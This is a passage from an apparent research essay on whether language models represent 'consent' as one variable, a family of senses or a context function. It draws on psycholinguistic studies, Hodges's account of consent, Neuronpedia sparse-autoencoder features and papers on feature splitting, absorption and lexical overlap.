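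Seventy-three clusters had an unusual distribution on at least one of the five measures. Concreteness stood out in 60 clusters, age of learning in 36 and pleasantness in 27. The results were weaker for sound, with 9 clusters, and for taboo, with 6, two of which depended on a single rated word each. A cluster may also stand out because of a related property. For example, the medical cluster counted as unusual for taboo, probably because it contains words such as "cancer".

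This is good evidence against the cloakroom-ticket version, at least for RoBERTa. The vector for "consent" probably already contains something about its meaning before the model processes any context. But k-means puts each token in exactly one cluster, so it can't show whether a vector contains one meaning or a blend of four. The study also examines only the lookup vectors and does not measure how much of their content later layers use. A defender of the context-function view can accept this evidence and say that the stored content is only one input to F.

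### Does a list of senses predict how people read?

Trott and Bergen studied a similar question in people. They tested whether dictionary senses alone predict how easily readers move from one use of a word to another, or whether the similarity of the contexts also matters. Participants read a sentence such as "They liked the marinated lamb", decided as quickly as possible whether it made sense, then did the same for a second sentence, where the lamb might be "roasted" (the same sense) or "friendly" (a different sense). The study used 104 ambiguous words, 74 of them polysemous. The researchers used two dictionaries to determine whether the sense had changed, and the distance between BERT's vectors for the word in the two sentences as a continuous measure of how different the two uses were.

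In the first experiment, 180 participants judged the second sentence correctly 89.3 per cent of the time when the sense stayed the same, and their correct answers took 1,068 milliseconds on average. When the sense changed, accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent and the average time rose to 1,159 milliseconds. The change of sense still had an effect when the analysis controlled for the distance BERT measured between the two contexts. When the analysis controlled for the change of sense, distance still affected response times but had no significant effect on accuracy. A second experiment with 187 people gave the same pattern. Even among pairs with the same sense, people responded more slowly when the two contexts were further apart.

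Neither the dictionary's list of senses nor BERT's distances were enough on their own to explain these readers' judgments. Trott and Bergen explain this with their mixed theory, in which sense categories bring uses of the same sense closer together and move uses of different senses further apart. They tried to reproduce this effect without the dictionary by stretching BERT's large distances and shrinking its small ones. Even with the settings that best fitted people's ratings of how related two uses are, this raised the correlation with those ratings only from 0.58 to 0.62. Adjusting the distances according to the dictionary's senses raised it to 0.77.

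The results count against both a strict family view and a pure context-function view, if findings about people also apply to models. But the finding about distance within one sense has other possible explanations. If dictionary senses are too coarse, a longer list of senses could account for some of the effect. BERT's vector for "lamb" also contains information about the word next to it, so people may respond faster to "roasted lamb" after "marinated lamb" because both phrases are about cooking, which would have little to do with the meaning of "lamb".

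People also keep inventing new senses, which is a difficulty for any fixed list. *A Continuous Approach to Metaphorically Motivated Regular Polysemy in Language Models* (Temerko, Garcia and Gamallo, 2025) used sentences such as "We can see the knee of the chair getting damaged". No dictionary gives this sense of "knee", but it follows the pattern of "leg". Other sentences, such as one about "the curry of the controller", follow no pattern. Across 190 English sentences, the more improbable the target word was for a model, the less acceptable people found the sentence, with a correlation of −0.78 for RoBERTa-large and −0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models also distinguished new senses that follow a pattern from those that don't.

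A list of stored senses could not produce this result by itself, but a list with rules for extending it could. The probabilities also concern the models' output, and when Temerko and colleagues instead compared the target word's vector with its sentence's vector, the correlation was positive in some models and layers and negative in others. For "consent", the question is whether a model can handle a new kind of permission, such as letting a company clone one's voice, by extending what it has already learned or only by adding another sense.

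### Consent to one thing rather than another

Besides these arguments about words in general, there is a reason to think that "consent" in particular depends on context, even within a single sense. In *Consent and Concepts*, an MIT doctoral dissertation, Hodges (2020) argues that people always consent to one thing rather than certain others, just as someone who prefers Thai food must prefer it to something else. A claim about consent therefore involves a person, an option and a set of alternatives, and the alternatives usually come from the conversation without anyone mentioning them.

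In one of Hodges's examples, a doctor offers a cancer patient, John, a choice between painful radiation therapy and no treatment. John agrees to the radiation. Later he learns that surgery would have been just as effective and much less painful. Before learning this, he would have said that he consented to radiation. Afterwards, he could reasonably say that he didn't, because he hadn't known all the options. According to Hodges, both answers can be true, because John consented to radiation rather than no treatment, but not to radiation rather than no treatment or surgery.

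Both answers use "consent" in its medical sense, about the same patient and the same treatment, so a variable that recorded only the sense would have the same value in both cases. But a family of different variables could still handle the example. If one variable represents what John agreed to and another represents whether his agreement was informed, the first explains the "yes" answer and the second explains the "no" answer. This is close to Westen's distinction between factual and legal consent.

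That reply works less well for Martha, whose girlfriend Jane is drunk and offers to drive her home. Martha consents to Jane's driving her home, but it seems wrong to say that she consents to a drunk driver's driving her home. Martha's state of mind and the validity of her agreement are the same in both claims. On Hodges's account, the two descriptions bring different alternatives to mind. The first makes us consider who should drive, and the second whether the driver should be sober. One could reply that Martha did consent to a drunk driver and that the second claim only sounds wrong. Hodges counts it against the ordinary view that it has to explain away such intuitions, though some readers may accept this.

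The dissertation also gives a provisional definition. Someone consents to X rather than the alternatives X₁, X₂ and so on when she gives up her right to object in a certain set of situations, by communicating that she intends to. The set contains every situation that is

1. similar enough to X, and
2. more similar to X than to any of the alternatives.

Under this definition, someone who consents to a caress rather than being left alone also consents to a clumsy caress that turns into a scratch, but not to a punch. The definition does not specify how to measure similarity, and Hodges offers it only as an illustration. Still, it shows why a short list of senses might fail, since there is no obvious limit to the sets of alternatives a conversation can bring up.

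The definition also gives some support to the single-variable view. The rule is the same for surgeons and websites, and only the option and the alternatives change, just as "prefer" keeps its meaning whichever dishes are being compared. A model could have one variable for whether someone has given up the right to object, and represent the alternatives separately. The context would determine the variable's value, as all three views allow.

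One could test how a model handles this by writing two versions of John's story, only one of which mentions surgery, and asking the model in each whether he consented to radiation rather than the other options. If the answers differ, the medical sense alone doesn't predict them. One could then copy the vector at " consent" from one version into the other. If this changed the answer, the vector would contain something about the alternatives. An unchanged answer would be inconclusive.

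One extra variable, for whether the patient knew all the options, might be enough to predict the answers about John, but it would not be enough for Alice, another of Hodges's examples. A police officer who suspects Alice of selling drugs tells her that there may be a bomb in her flat. She says "I consent to a search", and he finds drugs. Hodges argues that she consented to a search rather than the risk of being blown up, but not to a search rather than being left alone. If the context-function view is correct, cases like Martha's and Alice's should keep requiring new variables. If a few variables chosen from some of these cases also predict the model's answers in the others, the family view can accommodate these cases.

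## Whether the number of consent features depends on the tool that finds them

If each feature were a detector for a specific concept, one could decide between one variable for consent, a family of variables and no fixed list by counting the detectors for consent in a model and comparing the total with what each view predicts. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, the web page for one large set of sparse autoencoders, describes a feature as essentially this kind of detector. Counting looks like the quickest method, because researchers have already trained sparse autoencoders on many open models. Neuronpedia has a search page that covers more than 50 million features and other vectors, and visitors can search the labels or run their own text through a model to see which features respond most.

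### What Neuronpedia lists for "consent"

These features concern "consent" itself, while most of the evidence so far has come from other words or other moral concepts. The table lists general features first, then those for research, privacy, publishing, contracts and sex. Language models wrote the labels, which are shortened here. The promoted words are selected from the ten tokens that each feature's direction makes most likely to come next. The last column gives the share of tokens in a large text sample that activate the feature at all. Neuronpedia numbers layers from 0.

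| Model and feature number | Layer | Features in dictionary | Label | Promoted words | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 3185 | 12 | 16,384 | Authorization and consent processes | permission, consent | 0.447% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 7002 | 35 | 16,384 | Consent and ethical guidelines | consent, permission, authorization | 0.832% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4952 | 22 | 32,768 | Consent in various contexts | consent, opt, informed | 0.029% |
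| Gemma-2-27B, 257 | 34 | 131,072 | The root "consens" | consens, consenting, voluntary, willingly | 0.048% |
| Gemma-2B-IT, 669 | 12 | 16,384 | Consent and consensual interactions | CONS, Consensus, Consent | 0.138% |
| GPT-2 small, 7447 | 7 | 24,576 | The concept of consent | consent, decree, authorizing | 0.024% |
| GPT-2 small, 22893 | 7 | 24,576 | Actions taken without permission | whatsoever, nor, provocation | 0.128% |
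| Gemma-2-2B, 580 | 0 | 16,384 | Informed consent and ethical approval in research | himſelf, Theſe, itſelf | 0.109% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 13021 | 3 | 16,384 | Consent and ethical approval in research | consent, consentement, consentimiento | 0.120% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 15521 | 20 | 16,384 | Informed consent in studies | fubject, clinical, researcher, participant | 0.584% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3081 | 1 | 16,384 | Medical terms related to consent and genetics | cart, bow, shout | 0.442% |
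| Gemma-2-2B, 5737 | 25 | 16,384 | Parental consent in research on children | parents, ouders, Eltern | 0.363% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 11163 | 14 | 16,384 | Cookies and user consent | consent, collects, tracking, Privacy | 0.298% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 41170 | 17 | 131,072 | User consent and personalization | opt, opting | 0.003% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 8448 | 13 | 16,384 | Consent and authorization in publications | rights, royalties | 0.329% |
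| Gemma-2-2B, 15552 | 24 | 16,384 | User agreements and consent to policies | hereby, agrees, acknowledge | 0.411% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 15291 | 10 | 16,384 | Non-consensual relationships and sexual violence | calitate, NgModule, social | 0.438% |
| GPT-2 small, 7560 | 9 (attention output) | 24,576 | Responses to sexual assault and rape | rape, rapist, consensual | 0.125% |

The two most general features, both in Gemma-2-9B, promote "permission" together with "consent". The one in layer 35 is active on about one token in 120, far more often than ordinary text uses the word "consent", so it must respond to other words too. Another Neuronpedia feature promotes "permission" about twice as strongly as "consent", followed by "authorization", "approval" and "blessing". These features fit the proposal that the core of consent is permission, but they would also arise if the model merely grouped words that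 occur in similar sentences.

The narrower features do not all fit into the four domains of medicine, sex, contract and data protection. An author's consent to publication is a fifth kind, and parental consent occurs in several domains. Feature 7529 in layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B has a label about age restrictions and parental consent, and it promotes "underage", "age" and "adult". Age matters to consent in all four domains, so this feature could represent a condition for valid consent rather than a separate sense of the word.

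The labels for the sexual sense are mostly about violence. One Neuronpedia feature's label describes sexual violence and its effects on society, yet the word it promotes most is "consent", ahead of "Assault" and "battery". Another's label describes scenes of assault, but only one of its promoted words, "unwanted", is clearly related. Feature 6714 in layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B concerns testimony about sexual abuse. None of these labels describes two people agreeing to have sex. A feature for assault could be highly active in a story about rape and inactive in one about a willing couple, but it might be just as inactive in a recipe, so its inactivity would not give the rest of the model evidence that anybody had consented.

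The contractual feature in the table, 15552, promotes words typical of website terms, such as "hereby", "agrees" and "understands". Feature 853, in layer 21 of the same model, has a label about contractual obligations that doesn't mention consent. Another feature for contracts and obligations is active on 7 per cent of tokens and promotes "pursuant" and "Plaintiff", so it probably responds to legal prose in general. This pattern roughly fits everyday English, in which people agree to contracts rather than consent to them.

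A model may have a feature for, say, a landlord's consent even if a search doesn't find one. Searching the labels for "consent" would miss feature 10587 in layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. Its label mentions only data privacy and compliance, but the feature might well be active on the cookie-banner sentence. Running the four example sentences through the model to see which features are active would be a better search, because it does not depend on the labels.

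### When labels mislead

A feature's label can differ widely from the words it promotes. Feature 3081 in Gemma-2-9B has a label about medical consent and genetic information, but it promotes "cart", "bow", "shout" and "scream", with "consent" only ninth. Feature 6503, in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, has a label about consent, ethics and privacy but promotes "Manual", "handbook" and "atlas". The transcoder feature from the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, whose shorter label is "consent", is also doubtful. According to Neuronpedia, it is active on 1.562 per cent of tokens, so "consent" can describe at most a small part of what it responds to.

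Labelling methods concentrate on the passages where a feature is most active, which partly explains such cases. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the labels of four features, chosen for their straightforward meanings, fitted about 1,000 activations of each. The labels fitted the strongest activations very well and weaker ones less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. The team found it harder to measure how reliably a feature is active on text that matches its label. A feature could therefore have an accurate label, "medical consent", and still be inactive on many hospital consent forms.

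The promoted words can also mislead. The calculation takes a feature's direction straight to the model's output and skips every layer in between. A feature in layer 1 has most of its effect through those layers, so feature 3081 may still be related to consent even though its promoted words include "cart" and "bow". Promoted words can be informative in early layers, though. Feature 13021, in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, strongly promotes "consent" in English, French and Spanish, so its label, which is about research ethics, seems too narrow.

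Every feature has a top-ranked token, even if it promotes nothing in particular. Feature 27630 in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B has a label about consent and voluntary actions, but its ten most promoted tokens are unrelated and all score 0.06 or 0.07. By comparison, "consent" scores 0.37 for feature 4952 in the same model. The long-s spellings listed for two research-ethics features in the table are probably also accidental, since neither label concerns old books.

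Labels for the same feature can also differ in meaning. Feature 11809 in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B has two labels about data protection and privacy, and a third that is "data protection and conspiracy theories". Feature 106546 in Gemma-2-9B-IT has one label about a lack of consent in relationships and another that is "permission, consent, knowledge". It promotes "consulted", "consent" and "consensus", so "words that begin with 'cons'" would be a third plausible description.

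Adding information to the labelling prompt may help. EleutherAI, a research organisation, describes a prompt that has the labelling model identify interesting tokens, find what the passages have in common and list the tokens the feature promotes before writing a description. But a single description still fits poorly when a feature responds to two unrelated things.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. The PRISM method collects passages on which a feature is highly active, groups similar passages together and has a language model describe each group. A feature can then have several descriptions, and PRISM also scores how much they differ. In the paper's comparisons, PRISM's descriptions were more accurate than those from methods that give only one per feature. PRISM might help show whether conspiracy theories make up a real group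 among the passages for feature 11809 or whether the labelling model gave too much weight to one or two passages.

However, several descriptions do not imply several senses. Suppose a feature responded to " consent" in exactly the same way on hospital forms, in leases and on cookie banners. PRISM could sort these texts into three groups by topic and would then produce three descriptions, even though the feature does not distinguish between senses of the word.

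### Comparing features from the same layer

The rows in the table do not add up to a count for any model. They come from six models, and the directions of a feature in Llama and one in Gemma cannot even be compared, because the two models have different activation spaces. Features from different layers of one model may also be successive versions of the same thing. A fairer count uses a single dictionary. The one for layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B has at least three features with "consent" in their labels:

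- Feature 6655, labelled as the concept of consent in law and health, promotes "Cons", "Kons" and "Constellation".
- Feature 1987, labelled as privacy policies and user consent, promotes "privacy", "GDPR" and "CCPA", the name of a Californian privacy law.
- Feature 7754, labelled as ethical approval and consent in research, promotes "approval" and "permission".

No form of "consent" is among the ten words that feature 1987 or feature 7754 promotes most, so they may not be separate consent features for data protection and medical research. Feature 1987 may represent privacy policies, which often mention consent. Feature 7754 seems to combine an ethics committee's approval of a study with a volunteer's consent to take part, although different people make these decisions. The words that feature 6655 promotes suggest that it has more to do with how the word "consent" begins than with what it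 means.

Two autoencoders have been trained on the same layer 6 activations of GPT-2 small. The first has 46,080 features and was trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as copy its activations. Its feature 7850 has a label about the word "consent" and promotes "decree", "consent" and "permission". The second has 24,576 features. Its feature 128 has a label about seeking or granting approval and promotes "authorizing" and "waiver", but not "consent". The second autoencoder may also contain a consent feature, so this comparison does not show that the two have different numbers of them.

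An autoencoder can also divide consent in ways unrelated to its senses. Feature 22893 in GPT-2 small promotes "whatsoever" and "nor", which could follow "without her consent". Two other Neuronpedia features with labels about acts without consent promote "permission", "authorization" and "informing", which could follow "without". All three features may concern the same idea at different points in a phrase. Features that differ only in their position in a phrase would not support the family view, which is about senses.

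### Feature splitting

The width of a dictionary affects how finely it divides a concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of several sizes on a small one-layer model. They found that a feature in a narrow dictionary often corresponded to several more specific ones in a wider dictionary, which they called feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues later found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. These counts don't measure how many senses "San Francisco" has.

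A hypothetical model shows how the same could happen with consent. Suppose again that in domain k, consent shifts the activation by hₖ = c + rₖ, a common part plus a specific one. For simplicity, suppose also that c and the four specific parts all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. An autoencoder could represent these shifts in three ways:

| Features for consent | Squared error left | Sum of feature activations |
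|---|---|---|
| One, with direction c | 1 | 1 |
| Four, with directions (c + rₖ)/√2 | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Five: c and each rₖ separately | 0 | 2 |

Training minimises the error plus λ times the sum of activations. The figures ignore the small reduction in activations that this penalty causes. A narrow dictionary with room for only one consent feature might use c, which leaves half of the squared length of each shift unexplained. A wider dictionary could remove the error with either four or five features, but four give a lower penalty, so it would tend to have one feature for each domain and none for consent in general, even though the hypothetical model has a common part that it could use in all four domains.

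A split can reflect a real distinction in the model rather than an artefact. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature that responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one of which responded to base64 that encoded ordinary text. The researchers had not known that the model made this distinction. Similarly, a split between medical and sexual consent could reveal a difference that the model uses.

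A dictionary also has fewer features available for such distinctions than its width suggests, because some features are dead. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent of the features were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features.

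### Feature absorption

A wider dictionary can also contain a general feature that fails to activate on some of the words it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe this in *A is for Absorption*, using features for the first letter of a word. They chose spelling because the correct answer is known for every token. Some features that appeared to mean "starts with S" were active on most such words but not on a few, such as "short". A separate feature for "short" encoded its first letter instead. The team called this feature absorption, and concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity was not enough to get rid of it.

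The hypothetical consent model shows why training can produce such gaps. Suppose a dictionary has room for two consent features, and medical texts are common enough to deserve one of them. It could use c for consent in general and r_med for what is specific to medicine. On a medical text both would be active, with activations of 1 each and a sum of 2. Alternatively, the medical feature could have the direction (c + r_med)/√2. It could then represent the whole medical shift by itself with an activation of 1.41, as long as the general feature was inactive there. The general feature could have the activation

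f = max(0, c·h − r_med·h)

which is 1 − 0 = 1 in the other three domains and 1 − 1 = 0 in medicine. The two solutions reconstruct every text equally well, but the one with the gap has the lower penalty.

Someone examining this dictionary would see a feature that was active for sex, contracts and cookies but not for surgery. They might wrongly conclude that the model represents medical consent separately from every other kind, even though the common part c is present in the activations for all four. A developer who used the general feature as a monitor would get no signal from hospital forms. They might not learn this from the feature's label, because a language model that saw only the passages where the feature was active could reasonably describe it as "consent in various contexts".

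No published test shows whether absorption has affected any of the features in the table. One could check by training a probe for consent on texts from all four domains and looking for places where the probe detects consent but the supposedly general feature is inactive. If a more specific feature is active there and its direction contains a large part of the probe's direction, absorption is a likely explanation.

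### Is there a right size?

If a dictionary of one particular width were correct, its features would be canonical units, which form a unique and complete list and cannot be broken down any further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used autoencoders of different sizes to test whether a dictionary's features are complete and whether they can be broken down.

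A method called stitching tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by moving features into it from a larger one. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so they contained information it lacked. Others duplicated information it already had and could only replace existing features. A hypothetical feature for parental consent could be either type. If it improved the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary lacked some information about parents. If it could only replace a general consent feature, the larger dictionary had divided the same information in a new way.

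To test whether features can be broken down, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features. (Levinson's penalty, which separated baking cookies from browser cookies, also uses this kind of second autoencoder.) Many features turned out to be combinations, such as a feature for Einstein that broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. A feature for informed consent might break down into permission, medicine and research.

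The smaller dictionaries were therefore incomplete, and many features in the larger ones were not basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size that suits the task or looking for another method. A canonical list may still exist, and a different method could find it, but these results make it difficult to treat four consent features in one dictionary as the model's own list of senses. The PS-Eval results, where improvement levelled off as dictionary size increased, are compatible with this conclusion because the best size for one test may not be correct for every concept.

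Developers have to choose a dictionary size. For one of the Gemma 3 models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists dictionaries with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million features, and generally recommends one of the middle two sizes. A person who counted the consent features in one layer could get a different number from each dictionary.

### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to keep general features when a dictionary gets wider. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe them in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The first few thousand features form a small dictionary, which is part of a larger one, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the features outside it. In simplified form, training minimises

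‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ_n‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

where ĥ₁ uses only the smallest dictionary and ĥ_n uses all M features.

Suppose that in the hypothetical consent model the smallest dictionary has room only for the general feature. If that feature were inactive on medical texts, the smallest dictionary would not reconstruct any of their consent shift, and its squared error on those texts would rise from 1 to 2. Absorption would reduce the penalty by only 0.59λ, so it would lower the total loss only if λ were above about 1.7. The general feature would therefore normally stay active in all four domains, and the larger dictionaries could add what is specific to each.

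On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that these autoencoders had less absorption than standard ones and gave better results when a few features were used to detect or remove a concept, though reconstruction was slightly worse. Google has since adopted the technique for its Gemma 3 autoencoders, and Google DeepMind's announcement of them, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), credits it with finding more useful concepts and fixing certain flaws in the earlier set. According to Neuronpedia, dictionaries released for Gemma 4 in May 2026 are also of this type.

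The number of consent features found with Matryoshka training also depends on the method's design. Much like the tree-shaped autoencoder of Muchane and colleagues, the method is built on the assumption that general features come first. The sizes of the inner dictionaries affect the count too. If the smallest dictionary had room for all four domain features, it could reconstruct everything without a general feature, and there would be no advantage in keeping one.

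The available examples for consent do not show that the newer features are easier to interpret. In Gemma-3-12B-IT, feature 1263 of layer 12 has the label "express consent or permission". Its activation rate rounds to 0.000 per cent, the words it promotes are unrelated to consent, and it makes the token "Consent" less likely. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, feature 71653 of layer 31 has the label "freely given consent", which resembles the wording of the GDPR, but it promotes "condemnation", "intangible" and "aristocratic". Two features are too few to judge a method, and the promoted words might again miss the features' effects through later layers.

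### Asking for exactly one feature

An experimenter can also decide in advance that a concept will have one feature. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, point out that an ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee a feature for the concept one is interested in. They trained theirs on the output of an MLP in Llama-3-8B, with 24,576 features, and reserved one feature for a labelled concept such as toxicity. Training minimised

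L = L_reconstruction + L_label

where the second term penalises the reserved feature when it fails to predict the label.

To see how widely information about the concept was spread, the team built decision trees that classified texts from feature activations. Trees using the reserved feature needed up to 98 per cent fewer nodes to reach an F1 score of 0.9 than trees using an ordinary autoencoder's features. The team could also use the feature to steer the model. Multiplying it by −100 reduced the toxicity of continuations by about 15 per cent on average, and by up to 30 per cent for highly toxic prompts, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

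A developer could presumably train a consent feature in the same way, using labels for whether somebody had consented in each of the four domains. This might be the most practical option for a developer who wants a single monitor, but success would not show that the model itself has a single variable for consent. Training could combine four unrelated variables into one feature because the labels put them in one category, as with the probe that reads along u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄. Härle and colleagues obtained one toxicity feature from a model, while an ordinary autoencoder spread toxicity over many features in the same model.

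### What a count can say about the three views

The single-variable view predicts general features such as the one in layer 35 of Gemma-2-9B, and these features are mild evidence that different kinds of consent have something in common. If four domains had shifts of equal length at right angles and were equally frequent, a dictionary with room for one consent feature could reconstruct as much by representing one domain as by averaging all four, and representing one would have a lower penalty. A feature that is active in all four therefore suggests some overlap. But the overlap could be shared spelling or legal phrases, and only tests on matched sentences can establish how often features ignore the sense of a word. No dashboard shows that a feature is high when someone consents, low when they refuse, and used by later layers in both cases.

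The features for research, cookies, publishing and user agreements are what the family view predicts, but their number has little significance. The hypothetical model produced four domain features from activations with a common part. Each pair of those features has a cosine of

(c + rᵢ)·(c + rⱼ)/2 = 0.5

so they are 60 degrees apart. One can describe exactly the same activations as one common variable with four corrections, or as four overlapping variables. An autoencoder chooses a description according to its width and its penalty. To find out which one matches what the model does, researchers would have to change c while leaving each rₖ alone, and then the reverse, and see which change affects the model's conclusions about consent.

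Under the context-function view, wider dictionaries should keep revealing new features for consent indefinitely. But the feature for San Francisco also kept splitting, so growth alone is weak evidence for that view. A count that stopped growing would be more informative. One could run the same large set of consent texts through all four dictionary widths available for a Gemma 3 layer and use stitching to count only the features that add information. If that count levelled off, at six for example, while the rest of the dictionary kept growing, it would be much more plausible that the model represents consent with a short list of variables. If each new kind of consent, such as permission to clone a voice, needed another feature that no mixture of the earlier ones could replace, the context-function view would gain support.

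## Whether senses overlap because of shared meaning or shared spelling

Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active at " consent" in all four example sentences, which are about operations, sex, subletting and cookies. The feature may respond to their shared meaning, that one person permits what another wants to do. Or it may respond only to the token " consent", in which case it would be just as active in "The word consent has seven letters". The feature supports the single-variable view only if it tracks the meaning. Some overlap from spelling is almost certain, because all four occurrences start from the same lookup vector.

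### Separating the word from its meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between senses comes from the word itself. They chose 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of English texts from the 1960s in which people have marked the senses of words. For each word they compared pairs of sentences of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
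|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different words | "bank" as a lender and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

For every sentence, the study recorded the activations of each layer's MLP neurons at the word in question. It measured the overlap between two sentences as the cosine similarity of these activations. If overlap came mainly from shared meaning, pairs with synonyms should overlap more than pairs that use one word in two senses. Instead, the pairs that use the same word overlapped more in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. A smaller test on 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences gave the same result in three of the models.

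To compare the two effects, the researchers defined a lexical contribution ratio:

R = (S_word − S_meaning) / (S_both − S_neither)

Each S is the average overlap for one kind of pair, and its subscript shows what the two sentences share. If R is above 0, a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning does. If R is 1, the shared word accounts for all of the overlap.

In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, S_word was 0.117, S_meaning was 0.076 and R was 0.45. The denominator must therefore be about

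(0.117 − 0.076) / 0.45 ≈ 0.091

Suppose that a shared word adds F to the overlap, a shared meaning adds M, and a pair that shares both gets F + M. Then F + M ≈ 0.091 and F − M = 0.041, so F ≈ 0.066 and M ≈ 0.025. Under this assumption, a shared word adds about 2.6 times as much to the overlap as a shared meaning. The split is rough, because although Ait Hou and Hwa report that the two effects depart from simple addition by less than 0.04 in every model, 0.04 is nearly half of 0.091.

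Another weakness is that only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) also finds that language models generally handle synonymy poorly, which may account for some of the missing overlap between synonyms and make R too high.

### Do the layers add anything?

Ait Hou and Hwa also computed R from the lookup vectors alone. They argue that if R in the MLP neurons exceeds this baseline, the effect does not come from the input alone. The baseline is high because two uses of one token have identical lookup vectors, which makes S_word and S_both about 1. R is below 1 only because synonyms have more similar vectors than unrelated words do.

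Across eight models, the baseline ranges from 0.71 to 0.89. The paper lists later layers for six of them:

| Model | Baseline | First layer | Highest later value listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.629 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.700 |
| BERT | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.566 |
| ELECTRA | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.542 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.516 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.476 |

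BERT and ELECTRA, which can use the text on both sides of a word, never reach the baseline. The other four models exceed it in the first layer and then fall below it, though the paper reports only about every fifth layer for the two largest models. By the paper's own criterion, these results give little evidence that the layers add to the effect. A simpler explanation that fits the results is that the senses share a lookup vector, whose influence shrinks as later layers add other information. The finding that a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning holds under either explanation.

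### Sense-blind neurons and features

The overlap could come from a few neurons that respond similarly to both senses of a word, or from small similarities across all neurons. To find out, Ait Hou and Hwa compared each neuron's average activation for the two senses and divided the difference by the spread within each sense. They called a neuron sense-selective if the result was above 2, and sense-blind if the result was below 0.5 and the neuron was reasonably active. In almost every layer they examined, fewer than 1 per cent of neurons were sense-selective.

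They applied a similar test to published sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active on an ambiguous word were sense-blind, depending on the layer and the model. A GPT-2 dictionary with four times as many features did no better overall. The share of sense-blind features rose in four of the five layers tested, with the largest increase from 17.7 to 22.4 per cent.

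A feature that doesn't distinguish a word's senses does not necessarily encode its spelling, though. The paper's main example is a GPT-2 feature that responds alike to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form. But a feature that responds to so many words can hardly identify any one of them, and this one is active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. It more likely tracks something very general, such as grammar.

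A feature in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) is a better candidate for a spelling feature. Its most active token is always "nasty", whether the text is about people, infections, substances or software. But all these uses share the meaning "unpleasant", so the feature might respond to that meaning instead of the spelling. Only a test with other words, such as "unpleasant", could show which it responds to. The same problem arises with a feature for "consent".

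Ait Hou and Hwa's probe results are also inconclusive. A probe on sense-selective neurons identified the sense 91 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for random neurons and 42 per cent for sense-blind ones. All three groups reached about 85 per cent when identifying the word, so the sense-blind neurons do contain information about the word, but no more than random neurons do.

### Removing neurons and directions

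To see whether these neurons affect GPT-2's predictions, the researchers replaced their activations with average values and measured the change in perplexity. They did this for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group. Specificity is the size of the difference between the changes for the two senses:

| Neurons removed | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
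| Change for sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

On average, removing sense-selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as removing sense-blind ones. Most of this difference comes from sense B. For sense A, removing the selective neurons was only about twice as specific as removing random ones, and removing random neurons changed the perplexity on sense-A sentences more. GPT-2's accuracy at distinguishing senses also fell more without the selective neurons, by 8 percentage points compared with less than 1 without the blind ones. In models with 12 or 13 billion parameters, the selective neurons had only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much influence on the predictions as the other groups.

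In another experiment, the researchers removed directions instead of neurons. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation of the word's synonyms from the word's own activation, then found the main directions along which these differences vary. Removing 20 of these directions, at most 1 per cent of the dimensions, shrank the gap between S_word and S_meaning by 60 per cent in GPT-2 (from 0.119 to 0.047) and by 66 per cent in Pythia-1B (from 0.097 to 0.033). The paper's figure of 37 to 51 per cent is the fall in R. Removing 50 directions reversed the gap.

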